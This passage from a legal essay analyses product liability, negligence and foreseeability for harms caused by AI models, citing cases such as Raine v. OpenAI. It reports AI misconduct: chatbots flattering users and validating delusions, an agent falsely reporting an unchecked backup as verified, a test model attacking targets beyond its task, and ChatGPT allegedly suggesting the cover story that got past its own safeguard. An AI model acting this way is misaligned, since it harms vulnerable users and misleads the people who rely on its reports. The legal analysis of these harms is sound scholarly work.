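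*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI company's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses that such a calculation needs. Claimants will certainly ask for these assessments. But Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author, argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a company never estimates how many users have delusions, claimants can't obtain that estimate. California partly counters this by requiring the developer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which will be hard to do without figures.

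A developer that tests its model may still measure the wrong thing. According to the Raine complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on handling self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. An expert who relied on the single-question score would estimate the risk as zero.

### Does breaking the developer's own specification count?

A claimant might avoid this arithmetic by arguing that the model departs from its intended design. Some developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. If the specification is the intended design, a model that flatters would have a manufacturing defect, like the cracked guard on a single saw, and the claimant would not have to prove an alternative design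 or weigh any costs.

The legal definitions support this argument. The Restatement's test is only whether the product "departs from its intended design". In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), also reprinted by CALI, the Texas Supreme Court required a departure from the maker's "specifications or planned output", and a ban on flattery looks like a specification of output. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concedes that the old categories fit AI poorly but sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. It is also fair to hold a company to a standard it wrote and published.

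The main difficulty is that every copy of the model has the same weights. The court in *Barker* identified a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with the maker's intended result or with other units from the same production line. The second comparison isn't possible here because no copy is free of the disposition. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies the usual categories to AI agents and treats a defect that affects every product on the market as a design or warning defect.

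A specification also probably does not count as a design. The company whose saw guard sticks in sawdust surely wanted the guard to close, and may have said so in its brochure. Courts still call the fault a design defect because it comes from the drawings. If what a maker wanted its product to do counted as the design, almost every design defect would become a manufacturing defect.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on liability for AI, develops this point in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. An airbag's designers specify the physical conditions in which it must inflate, and an airbag that inflates as specified has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. AI developers write goals such as "filter harmful content", so any harmful content that gets through departs from what they intended. If every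 such departure counted as a malfunction, developers would be liable for even unavoidable failures, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures. They could avoid this liability by publishing vaguer goals or none, which would leave users worse off.

The claimants suing OpenAI have another reason not to argue that ChatGPT departed from its design, since the Raine complaint says it was "functioning exactly as designed". The complaint instead alleges that the Model Spec gave the model conflicting instructions, requiring it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume good intentions and not ask users what they meant. If that is right, the specification itself is faulty, and the claim is one of defective design.

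For most trained dispositions, the objections are stronger than the argument. The closest thing a model has to a drawing is its training recipe, meaning the data, the rewards and the order of the steps. A manufacturing defect would be a departure from that recipe, such as an engineer mistakenly reversing a reward and training the model to prefer the answers it should avoid. Breaking a precise promise might also qualify. If a developer specified that its model would validate delusions in no more than 1 in 10,000 test conversations, and the released model did so in 1 in 50, the model would be much like a hinge outside its tolerance. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests that a rule against conflicts of interest in commercial transactions may be clear enough for companies to build AI agents that follow it and to show that they did.

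The specification is still useful evidence in a design case. A developer that has told the public its model should not flatter them will find it awkward to count flattery among the benefits. In the invented example, the developer would find it much harder to defend the $1 or $5 that each user supposedly loses from a blunter chatbot. The specification may also raise an ordinary consumer's expectations.

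### The objection that nobody can find the faulty part

National Law Review reports that AI developers argue design-defect analysis may not suit language models, because no one can trace an output to a particular piece of programming. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to identify and fix a design defect in an AI. Geistfeld writes on LexBlog that many tort scholars think defects in AI are infeasible to prove in ordinary cases. If so, mainstream tort theory would make commercial AI distributors liable for the harm without proof of defect, though Geistfeld thinks the theory is biased towards this result.

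Contrary to the objection, the claimant can identify a training decision as the fault, without finding which of the model's billions of weights is responsible. In the flattery case, the alleged fault is a decision to reward answers that users liked without a strong enough check on flattery. That decision is as specific as the position of a fuel tank, and reruns with another version of the model can show its effect.

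*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that no engineer can certify a model's behaviour on every possible input. A full-length prompt to the now-obsolete GPT-4 could take about 10^640,000 forms. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't excuse a failure that occurs in 12 per cent of conversations on a known subject.

The objection is serious when the developer knows of the disposition and nobody knows how to train it away. The claimant then has no alternative design to propose and usually loses under the Restatement. In California, he could still rely on consumer expectations or argue that the risks of selling the chatbot at all outweigh the benefits. The Carrier complaint cites a California statute that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute only removes that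 defence, so Carrier still has to prove a defect.

#### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Under what lawyers call the malfunction doctrine, courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect without identifying it. If a new coffee maker catches fire and destroys itself, for example, its owner does not have to show which wire failed. Section 3 of the Restatement requires that the accident be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and that it not result solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale.

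The Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026) shows the doctrine's limits. Millentine Coates said the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off for no reason in 2016 and made her crash. The car's control module had not recorded the event. Her expert recommended taking the module apart, but nobody did. In August 2026 the court refused to apply the doctrine because the car still existed and she could have inspected it further. It acknowledged that other courts disagree about whether the product has to be missing. It added that after 14 years, three owners and several repairs, she could not show that any defect dated from the original sale.

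A model's weights do not wear out, so a defect found years later was probably there at release, unless someone changed the model in between. The developer usually still has a copy, which counts against the claimant under *Coates*, even though the claimant cannot examine it without a court order. If the developer has deleted the version the claimant used, the product is lost through no fault of the claimant, and the doctrine should apply. A developer facing such a claim would therefore be wise to keep old versions.

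Claims about flattery face another obstacle. JD Supra's *A Bridge Too Far* describes a 2021 decision in which the Idaho Supreme Court refused to infer a defect because the injury was a known risk that could occur even when the product worked as intended. A developer could say the same of occasional flattery, but that argument poorly fits weeks of validation.

### Warnings, and duties after release

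The Raine and Carrier complaints also claim a warning defect, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn of psychological dependency. The Raines say a proper warning would have let them monitor their son's use.

A warning claim avoids the argument about training, since the developer could have added a sentence to the screen at almost no cost. But it is hard to show that the sentence would have helped. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI did not help in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A more pointed warning such as "this chatbot tends to agree with you" might work better, but a man who is certain about the coded messages may think it applies to other people. Warnings to relatives or deployers seem more promising. A deployer that knows a model validates delusions can add a filter or choose another model.

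Geistfeld would give warnings a larger role. Under the consumer-expectations test he favours, people adequately warned of an inherent danger do not expect the developer to remove all the risk. That avoids the perfection tax, but a developer might then publish a long list of dangers and leave the training unchanged. Under the Restatement's commentary, however, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

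Under the Restatement, courts judge a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. That works for a saw, which stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a chatbot changes repeatedly while people are using it. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that product liability can handle products that learn and go through many versions. The simplest way to do so is to treat each update as a new distribution. The claimant then has to identify the version that caused the harm, and the developer cannot defend that version by showing that the first one was safe.

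Section 10 of the Restatement also imposes a duty to warn after sale when the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk. The seller must be able to identify the people at risk and reach them with a warning they can act on. Those people must also be probably unaware of the danger, and the risk must justify the effort. A saw maker often fails to reach its customers, but a chatbot company can show every user a message the same day. If it learns that its model is validating delusions, it has little excuse for waiting until the next release to warn users.

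A duty to withdraw the model is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller began one voluntarily and did it carelessly. Neither duty achieves much for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer may not know who has a copy.

### The European directive

Several of these questions have different answers under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

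Under the new directive, software is a product even when it is supplied over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. But information is not a product, so the argument over whether a chatbot's replies are ideas could reappear in Europe.

Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The same test covers manufacturing, design and warnings, so a claimant has little reason to argue about whether a model specification is a design. The court must consider any ability the product has to learn or gain new features after sale, and the needs of the people it is for. The court may not find a product defective solely because a better one exists or comes out later. A claimant therefore could not win just by comparing two versions of a chatbot, though the comparison would help.

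Under the directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, the court considers the product's safety up to the moment that control ends. A developer that runs its own chatbot and updates it every month keeps control of it, so the developer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

The rules of evidence differ most. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these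 presumptions, and it still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

Coates lost partly because she could in theory have found the fault in her car. In Europe, a claimant can benefit from the fact that a defect is hard to prove, even when the product still exists. The man in the flattery case would probably have a better chance there, and the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

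### The deceiving agent

A defect is easier to prove in the deceiving-agent case. An agent that skips the check on a backup but reports the backup finished and checked fails at the job its owner bought it for, and a jury can see that without an expert. A California appeal court said of a loading-dock plate that flew apart, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." The developer could reply that backups, like wheel brackets, are a matter for specialists, but the complaint is about the false report, not how to copy records.

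The risk-utility test also favours the company that lost its records. Unlike flattery, which some users enjoy, a false report benefits nobody, so the developer can cite almost nothing except cost in its defence. One alternative is a short conventional program that compares the copy with the original before the agent may report success, which requires no change to the training. Another is a model trained to admit failure, as GPT-6 Astra did far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. Astra proves that a more honest model is possible, but it came later, so the company would still need evidence that OpenAI could have built one when it released Sol.

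The malfunction doctrine also fits, provided the company can rule out its own systems as the sole cause and the court does not require the model to be missing. A warning to "check the agent's work" would be sensible, but it would help the developer less than it might hope. The company had told the agent to check the copy, and a product is of little use if a person has to repeat its main task.

Even so, the company may recover nothing under American product liability, because its loss is purely financial. The European directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would cover neither the company nor its lost customer records.

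## Judge whether the developer should have foreseen the harm

The company that lost its backup and the stranger whose systems a test model broke into will probably not get compensation through product liability, so they may have to sue for negligence. The man in the flattery case may have to as well if a court decides that his chatbot is a service. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and the jury is not supposed to use hindsight.

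This lets the developer argue in its defence that it knew, as everyone in the field does, that models sometimes deceive people, but had no way of knowing when or how this one would. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how precisely a company has to foresee a harm and on what the developer knew.

### Duty, breach and scope

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds that American courts consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case.

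A judge first decides whether the developer owed the claimant a duty of care, and the case ends if there was none. In most states the judge considers whether harm was foreseeable when deciding this, though Arizona, Wisconsin and a few others leave foreseeability to the jury.

The jury then decides whether the developer breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. It considers how likely harm looked beforehand, how severe it might be and what precautions were available. The actual injury matters little to this decision. In one example, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent.

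The jury looks at the actual injury when it decides the scope of liability, which most courts call proximate cause. A claim can fail at this point if the type of injury was unforeseeable, events took a completely unexpected course, or the victim was outside the group at risk.

Failing to prevent a foreseeable harm is not always careless. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had landed in that road about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee another, but the House of Lords thought the risk too small to require a higher fence.

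Abungu worries most about duty, because a judge who describes the harm too narrowly can end a good case early. Suppose a hospital's AI agent wrongly puts a heart patient at the back of the queue for surgery, and the patient dies. Anyone could have predicted that an agent in charge of operating rooms might malfunction and injure a patient, even if hardly anyone could have predicted that exact scheduling error. Abungu wants judges to describe the harm broadly whenever an autonomous agent injures someone, and to leave the details to the jury.

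Florida's courts already do something like this, as the ruling on duty in *Garcia* showed. Sayidali points out in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that other states use different tests, so the same facts could lead to a different result there.

### How exact the foresight has to be

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package. The package contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards owed her no duty, because nothing about a small parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to someone standing so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented. He argued that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that a jury should decide which injuries are too remote.

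Cardozo's reasoning does not help the developer in the flattery case, because the victim was the chatbot's own user. The victim in the test-escape case was a stranger, which might help the developer, but a developer testing a model's hacking skills knows exactly what might get out, whereas the guards had no idea what was in the package.

Other cases concern the kind of harm. In 1951 the ship Wagon Mound spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961), the Privy Council therefore held the charterers not liable for the fire. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of harm.

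The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately and won. Their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and the charterers had no good reason to take that risk. The two results differ because the courts had different evidence about what an expert would have known, and claimants against AI developers can expect their results to vary for the same reason.

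In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords found in favour of an eight-year-old boy whose injuries were of a foreseeable kind, although they happened in an unexpected way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. The boy took one of the lamps to explore the manhole. The lamp fell in, and the paraffin vapour exploded. Nobody would have predicted an explosion, but the boy's injuries were burns, and a child playing with a paraffin lamp may well get burned.

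Maryland's highest court took a similar view in *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975). A teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned a friend, Nancy Moran. The cologne was mostly alcohol, and the bottle had no flammability warning. Fabergé said it could not have foreseen anyone doing this. The court held that it was enough for Fabergé to foresee that its cologne might somehow come near a flame, since people have both at home.

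### Knowing that models deceive, but not when

*Moran* weighs against the developer in the deceiving-agent case. The agent's tendency to report unfinished work as finished is like the alcohol in the cologne, and a customer who relies on the report is like the candle. If the developer knew of the tendency, it did not also have to foresee the particular error or when the company would need its records.

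A company with many customers has an especially weak excuse for not knowing when. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives a false report once in every 10,000 jobs and that customers give it 50,000 jobs a day. The developer should expect:

50,000 / 10,000 = 5 false reports a day

If failures are independent and average five a day, the chance of a day without any is e^−5, or about 0.7 per cent. The developer can foresee that some failures will happen without knowing which ones, just as an insurer knows that some houses will burn down without knowing whose. These failures are far more frequent than the stray balls in *Bolton*, where the cricket club faced one every five years.

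But a model deceives only some of the time, whereas cologne always burns near a flame. A developer that measured a deception rate of one in a billion might reasonably decide to do nothing more. So the rate matters to whether the developer was careless, even if the developer does not have to know which job will go wrong.

The flattery case is harder because the parties can describe the harm in different ways. The developer could say it expected flattery to produce bad poems and rash business plans, and that a worsening delusion is a different kind of harm, as fire is from fouling. The man's lawyer would cite *Hughes* to argue that a chatbot which agrees with everyone will foreseeably agree with people who are unwell, however the conversation develops. I don't expect courts to agree on this for the earliest chatbots.

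The developer's argument became much weaker in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI admitted that the problems with its GPT-4o update went beyond flattery. Any developer who read that would know that flattery could cause harms other than wasted money.

### What counts as knowledge

Sayidali concludes from *Garcia* that internal tests, safety evaluations and independent studies can all be evidence of foreseeability. The complaint in that case alleged that in 2021 Google had refused to release LaMDA, a chatbot its engineers had built. Google cited its safety and fairness policies, and employees worried that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Two of the engineers left and founded Character Technologies. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida called the complaint "replete" with allegations that the defendants knew of the risks. No court decided whether the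 allegations were true.

A system card is better evidence than an employee's worries, because the company publishes it, dates it and reports results for a named version. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra records that the older GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked a planted target. OpenAI could not now claim that it had no reason to expect such an attack from Sol. But the card does not prove what OpenAI knew when it released Sol, so a claimant injured before the card was published would need the dates of the internal tests.

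Publishing a card does not warn everybody either. A customer who never read it may still have a claim, because foreseeability depends on what the developer knew. Good test results can also help the developer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's claim, in its answer to the Raines, that GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including tests on users' mental health. The Raines' figures for long conversations suggest those tests were too easy.

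Research on other companies' models also counts. Cheng and colleagues' findings give every developer a reason to test for flattery. Earlier incidents also give developers reason to test their models. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes further suits against Character Technologies in Colorado and New York, a federal inquiry into seven companies' chatbots, and Florida's own suit against OpenAI in June 2026. An unproven complaint is poor evidence that a product is dangerous, but other companies can learn from it what to look for.

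### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage testing. A record of careful testing helps a company show that it took care, but it also shows that the company knew of the danger, and it may help prove what caused the injury. If the company knew, it can face punitive damages, which a jury awards to punish it. Makers of drugs and cars have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators require them to test. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI in the United States.

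Courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field. The best-known statement of this rule is in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), in which a federal appeals court upheld an award to a worker who had spent decades installing asbestos insulation. The makers had to keep up with the science and test their own products. A company that chooses not to investigate is therefore liable for dangers that a reasonable expert would have found.

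According to an article on Lawfare, courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers test for sycophancy before release, a developer that doesn't will have trouble explaining why.

I think this reply works well for known tendencies and badly for new ones. Doctors outside the asbestos industry could study sick workers, but much of the expertise on advanced models is inside the companies that build them, as Ramakrishnan stresses. If those companies all test less, an expert in the field also knows less.

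### A dog and a trading program

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either is strictly liable for the injuries it causes.

For dogs and other domestic animals, the common law traditionally holds owners strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that their animal has a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Many American states have since passed statutes that make owners liable even for a first bite.

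The traditional rule for dogs fits trained dispositions better than the rule for tigers does, because it depends on a known tendency. An owner who knows that a dog bites can't escape liability by saying he did not know whom it would bite. By analogy, a developer whose tests show that a model deceives people should not escape liability by saying it could not predict when the model would do so.

But the rule for dogs doesn't fit the flattery case well. Under the traditional rule, the owner of a bull is not strictly liable merely because bulls are dangerous, and flattery is likewise not unusual for a chatbot. The rule also covers only harm from the tendency the owner knew about. If a dog known to bite trips someone on the stairs, the owner is liable only if he was careless. So proof that a developer knew its model flattered people would not make the developer strictly liable when the model lied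 about a backup.

The rule also applies to whoever keeps the animal, not to the breeder. A developer that runs its own chatbot is the keeper, but if a deployer downloads the weights and runs the model, the deployer looks more like the keeper. That seems wrong for a tendency that came from the developer's training, because a developer has far more control over a model's character than most breeders have over a puppy's.

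*Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, deals with knowledge and software more directly. B2C2 used a computer program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut off the exchange's price data, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it, which could make the contracts void. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after the programs made them.

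The Court of Appeal asked instead whether the person who wrote B2C2's program had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had meant to exploit this. The majority found no such knowledge, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

The reasoning favours claimants against AI developers in two ways. The programmer had to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. The court was also willing to consider anything B2C2 learned while the program was running, up to the time of the trades. A developer that discovers its chatbot is validating delusions and leaves it running should likewise be judged on that knowledge.

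However, B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. It did what its programmer had written, so it made sense to use his knowledge in place of the program's. No programmer wrote flattery into GPT-4o, and its answers to the same prompt vary. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. Negligence largely avoids this question, because a court can ask what the company should have known without deciding whose state of mind counts for each answer.

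### Defences for dangers nobody could have known

A developer may admit that its model was dangerous but say that nobody could have known this at its release. American lawyers call this a state-of-the-art defence. In some states it defeats the claim, while in others it is only evidence for the jury. New Jersey's highest court refused to allow it in an asbestos case in 1982, then limited that ruling two years later.

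Courts also disagree about whether "state of the art" means the best knowledge available or the ordinary practice of the industry. The answer could decide a case about a chatbot released in early 2025. If OpenAI's competitors also had no release test for sycophancy, the company could meet the weaker standard of ordinary practice while ignoring a problem that researchers already knew about.

The European Union's version is the development-risk defence. Under the 2024 directive, a manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at release or while the manufacturer still controlled the product. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of usual industry practice. A developer therefore could not defend itself by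 showing that its competitors had also failed to test.

An English case on infected blood is the closest parallel to the case of a developer that knew models deceive but could not tell when. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The authority knew that some bags carried the infection, but for part of the period it had no test to identify them. The High Court held that the defence did not apply, because it protects producers only from unknown risks and this risk was known. If other European courts follow this reasoning, a developer that has published its model's rate of false reports could not use the defence on the ground that nobody can tell which report will be false.

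The defence varies between member states. Under the 1985 directive, countries could choose not to offer it. Finland and Luxembourg did not offer it at all, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such exclusions and add others for particular types of product if the public interest justifies them. A developer could therefore be liable in one country but not in another on the same evidence.

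### Whether unpredictability defeats negligence

Abungu describes a group of scholars who think negligence law will be hard to apply to AI. Yavar Bathaee argues that models find patterns no human can visualise. If even a model's builders cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person can hardly be expected to. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that nobody can know which precautions would be enough, so a careful developer may not be negligent when its system does something unexpected.

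Abungu replies that unpredictability is the developer's own choice. Developers use large neural networks for their performance, but could have used simpler methods that people can inspect, such as decision trees. This argument is not very persuasive for chatbots, since a decision tree can't hold a conversation. But a company doesn't have to sell a product it can't predict. If it sells one for profit, it seems fair that it shouldn't be able to use the unpredictability as an excuse.

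Herbosch and Weil both think a developer can be negligent if it could foresee the general type of harm. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil also argues that courts should impose strict liability where harm comes from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", because there is no precaution that the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid remarked that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no developer that had defended a suit over misaligned behaviour by calling the behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. The developers that were sued all said they had taken reasonable precautions. A developer that told a jury it had released a model despite being unable to control a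 serious risk would invite punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by validating a psychotic user's obviously false beliefs. The inference is that the developer either failed to look for a significant risk or found one and released the model anyway. It is strong if the behaviour is common, but much weaker if the failure is so rare that reasonable testing would have missed it.

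The case for strict liability is probably strongest for disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for disasters, so victims would not have to prove that anyone foresaw the harm.

Ramakrishnan objects that a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a company is worth less than $1 trillion and must choose between a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. Under negligence, choosing the safer option might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. This is a real advantage of negligence, but it assumes that the company would plan for its own bankruptcy.

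### A graded test for the three cases

A judge or analyst can grade a case by what people knew before the harm occurred.

| Knowledge before the harm | Effect on a negligence claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody in the field had seen or predicted the tendency. | The claim normally fails. |
| Research or incidents had revealed it in similar models. | The developer should have tested for it. The claimant has to show what a test would have found. |
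| The developer's tests or user reports had revealed it in this model. | Harm of the usual kind is foreseeable, and the dispute is about precautions. |
| The developer knew that it was injuring people and left the model running. | Foreseeability is hardly in dispute, and punitive damages are possible. |

*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) suggests asking whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the particular use, and whether a person could override it. If the harm would be serious and nobody could step in, a developer should act on weaker evidence.

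In the flattery case, whether the developer should have foreseen the harm depends on when it released the chatbot. Before April 2025, a developer could know that models flatter people and still dispute that delusions were a foreseeable result. A developer releasing a chatbot today can learn from the research, OpenAI's admissions and the lawsuits, so it should at least have tested long conversations with distressed users. If its own tests showed the chatbot validating delusions, the remaining question is how it responded. The developer may still raise the user's own conduct, which is a separate issue.

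Foreseeability is easiest to prove in the deceiving-agent case, because developers now measure how often their models make false claims about finished work. The company would have more difficulty proving that the developer owed it a duty of care, since courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cases where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This case is a good candidate for that extension, because a contractor who knowingly reported a skipped check as done could be liable for fraud.

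The test-escape case depends on what the developer had seen in earlier tests. California claims that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable. This claim is easier to accept if the model had already attacked targets outside its assigned task than if the only warning came from research on other models. After the summer of 2026, a developer that lets a model escape in a similar way will find it very hard to claim surprise, even if the model takes a new route and breaks into a different company.

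## Answer the defence that the user misused the model

Even when a developer should have foreseen a harm, it can argue that the user caused it. In the chatbot lawsuits, both sides often rely on the same conversation. The developer cites the user's requests and the rules he broke, while the claimant argues that the design drew him in and then helped him. Tort law's distinction between bad design and foolish use doesn't settle the dispute, because the design prompts some of the foolish use.

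### Misuse that a maker should expect

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The driver claimed that the steering's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors replied that cars are not meant for collisions, so it had no duty to design for them. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone, and reasoned that a maker that knows this has to take it into account. But the court limited General Motors' liability to the additional injury caused by the design.

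The driver in *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980) was plainly breaking the law, doing more than 100 miles per hour in a Mercury Cougar when the tread came off a tyre. Ford had sold the car with tyres unsuited to long driving above 85. It wrote in the manual that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but not whether the car had them. The Fifth Circuit held that Ford should have expected such speeds because it had marketed a powerful car to young drivers, and upheld its liability for failing to warn them.

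In California, where most of the known suits against OpenAI are pending, the standard jury instruction on this defence requires the maker to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Proof that the user did something reckless or forbidden is not enough.

Some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users will be in distress, just as some cars will collide, so *Larsen* is a good precedent for the man in the flattery case. Its limit on damages is harder to apply. If he was already ill when the conversations began, the developer might owe damages only for the extra months of treatment that the chatbot's agreement made necessary. When a user dies, the court can't measure an extra portion of the harm and has to decide whether he would otherwise have lived.

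### When somebody alters the product

Makers have a stronger defence if someone changed the product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a 17-year-old injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine. Reed-Prentice had fitted the machine with a clear safety gate, but the boy's employer had cut a hole in the gate to let strings of beads pass through. Reed-Prentice knew this, but New York's highest court still ruled in its favour. The court held that a maker is not liable for a design when a substantial later change to the product causes the injury, however foreseeable the change was. It added that makers do not have to design machines whose safety features are impossible to get around.

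Many other states reject this defence if the maker should have foreseen the alteration. New York has exceptions too. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), its highest court allowed a claim about a forklift with a removable overhead guard to proceed, because a jury could find that the maker had deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard.

*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) added another exception. A 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart had made it in 1961, and by 1962 the company knew that many buyers removed the guards and had begun to put warnings on new machines. The New York court held that a maker may have to warn about an alteration even when the alteration defeats a claim that the design was defective. Designing against every possible change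 can be very expensive, but a label costs almost nothing. The case then returned to the federal appeals court, which upheld a verdict for the worker. It reasoned that someone who knows a grinder is dangerous may still not know that guards exist.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features such as memory and flattery, and designed it to keep conversations going, so that users would depend on it. By March 2025, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. His parents say the chatbot gave him detailed information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They want damages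 and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own records. The company's systems flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm in December and more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, while Adam mentioned it 213 times. Those two counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

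OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it called the death a tragedy that ChatGPT had not caused, and said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI as blaming "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". "Unforeseeable" is the important word under California's jury instruction.

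ChatGPT's referrals to crisis resources help OpenAI because they show a safeguard operating repeatedly. But if ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of conversation. The complaint accepts that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, but alleges that it then answered the questions anyway. A jury would need to see what followed each referral, not just how many there were.

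The parties also disagree about whether Adam deceived the chatbot. According to the Wikipedia article on *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says he tricked ChatGPT about why he was asking and had also consulted other sources, including a suicide forum. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested the innocent explanation he then gave, while acknowledging that he might be asking for himself. If the log confirms this, he bypassed a safeguard in a way that ChatGPT had suggested to him.

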